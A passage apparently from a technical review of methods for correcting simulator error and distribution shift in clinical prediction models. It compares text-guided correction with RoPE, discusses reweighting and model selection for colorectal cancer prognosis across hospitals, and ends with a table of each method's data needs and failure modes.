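| Problem | Text-guided method | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with normal noise | 91% | 9% |
| Simple equations with several plausible answers | 93% | 28% |
| Parameters that form two crescents | 95% | −2% |
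| Epidemic with delayed case reports | 87% | 99.8% |
| Reaction times in a decision task | 101% | 80% |

RoPE did best on the epidemic problem, where the delays rearranged the case counts in a fixed way that can be worked out completely from known parameters. Its other results may understate how well it works, because Arunkumar and colleagues found no public code for RoPE and used their own simplified version. However, a version closer to the published description did even worse on the second problem. Giving it 200 observations at a time instead of 12 improved its estimates, but they were still worse than with no correction.

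The text-guided method also used data that would be hard to get in practice. It learned its corrections by comparing each observation with a simulator run under matching conditions. In the artificial problems, the observation and the simulation came from the same parameters. With real patients, nobody could run the matching simulation without already knowing the parameters. An alternative is to compare whole groups of observations, but this can fail to distinguish a simulator error from a difference in the patients' parameters.

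For real data, the researchers use another version, which infers the parameters, simulates an outcome from them and treats the difference between the simulated and observed outcomes as the simulator's error. On COVID-19 data from four countries, this reduced a measure of how badly the model predicted the observations from 6.93 to 3.16, largely by making its estimates less certain. This improvement does not show that the inferred parameters were right. In the oral drug example, this version would find no error, because the simulator reproduces every AUC perfectly with the wrong clearance.

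The text must also contain information about the simulator's error. Arunkumar and colleagues prove that the amount of this information limits the possible improvement. In one test, using text only weakly related to the error made the estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected.

### Adjusting a prognostic model with published averages

Developers sometimes have only published averages, not individual outcomes, from the places where doctors will use their model. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tests how useful such averages are, using data from patients at six hospitals who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The models were trained on data from real patients, but the same methods could apply to simulated ones.

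The researchers first trained a model to predict each patient's risk of recurrence within five years and sorted the patients into eight risk groups. They then gave each group a weight:

weight = expected share of patients in the group / share in the training data

The expected share came from the average and spread of recurrence in a meta-analysis, a study that combines results from several others. Weighting brought predicted risks closer to observed risks at other hospitals for four of five models of patients who had surgery and chemotherapy, and for three of five models of patients who had surgery alone. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50%. Weighting hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk.

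The paper calls these "concept weights", but they cannot correct concept shift in the strict sense. A patient's risk group depends on the predicted risk, which is calculated only from recorded characteristics. Two patients with the same characteristics therefore have the same weight even if the cancer returned in only one of them, so the weighting does not change P(Y|X). The benefit probably comes from a more typical mix of high-risk and low-risk patients.

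Correcting concept shift requires weights that depend on outcomes as well as inputs. In the kidney example, the ratios from the two classifiers would provide such weights. Among virtual patients with reduced function, weighting the underexposed by 4 and the rest by 0.67 raises the underexposed share from the simulated 10% to the true 40%.

The researchers also tried weights that combined the risk groups with differences in patient characteristics. These weights tended to do worse, probably because the published studies reported the characteristics inconsistently.

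### Choosing a model for a new hospital

A hospital that cannot retrain a model may be able to choose between existing ones. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* suggests picking the model whose training patients had the average outcome most similar to that of the hospital's own patients. Among patients who had surgery alone, about 22% at Johns Hopkins were alive without recurrence after five years, compared with 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. The Johns Hopkins model's predicted risks were off by an average of less than 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 35 in Graz.

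For each of the five hospitals with surgery-alone patients, the model from the most similar hospital had either the smallest or the second-smallest error. The correlation between the difference in average outcomes and the error was 0.80 for these patients and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. These correlations are less certain than the number of hospital pairs suggests, because each comparison included only five hospitals.

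A model whose predicted risks are accurate on average may still be of little use. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, where outcomes were similar, but it predicted a risk between 20% and 45% for nearly every patient. That range was too narrow to help doctors decide who needed more treatment.

Averages can also be similar only because errors cancel out, as in the kidney example with both shifts, so a hospital should compare outcomes within important groups as well as overall.

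### Data requirements and limits

| Method | Real data required | Shift it addresses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None, though published data help to set the range | Concept shift within the range of simulators | Reality is outside the range, or the range is too wide for useful predictions |
| Calibration | Inputs and outcomes | Concept shift from wrong parameter values | The equations are wrong and the parameters absorb the error |
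| Calibration with a discrepancy term | Inputs and outcomes from varied patients, ideally with separate evidence about the parameters | Concept shift from wrong equations | The data cannot separate the discrepancy from the parameters |
| Calibration weighted towards deployment | Inputs and outcomes, including some from the kinds of patient common in deployment, and importance weights | Covariate shift when the simulator is too simple | One setting cannot fit all the important groups, or the mix of patients changes again |
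| Residual correction or fine-tuning | Inputs and outcomes from the deployment population | Concept shift | There are too few outcomes, or new patients differ from those who supplied them |
| AICMET | Data from other people on the same drug and a few early measurements from the new person | Differences in how drugs behave and in how people process them | The drug behaves unlike any simulated one, or patients take repeated doses |
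| RoPE | Observations with known parameters and a batch of new observations | Concept shift in the link between parameters and observations | The simulator leaves out a parameter of interest |
| Flow-matching correction | Observations with known parameters | The same, and wrong assumptions about which parameters are common | Known cases are too few or unrepresentative |
| Text-guided correction | Observations with descriptions, and matching simulator runs in the main version | Concept shift that varies with the described conditions | The text does not identify the error, or wrong parameters hide it |
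| Weighting by predicted risk | Published average and spread of outcomes | Differences in the mix of high-risk and low-risk patients | Patients with the same characteristics have different outcomes |
| Choosing a model by average outcome | The hospital's average outcome | Either shift, if it changes the average | Errors cancel, or the chosen model gives everyone a similar risk |
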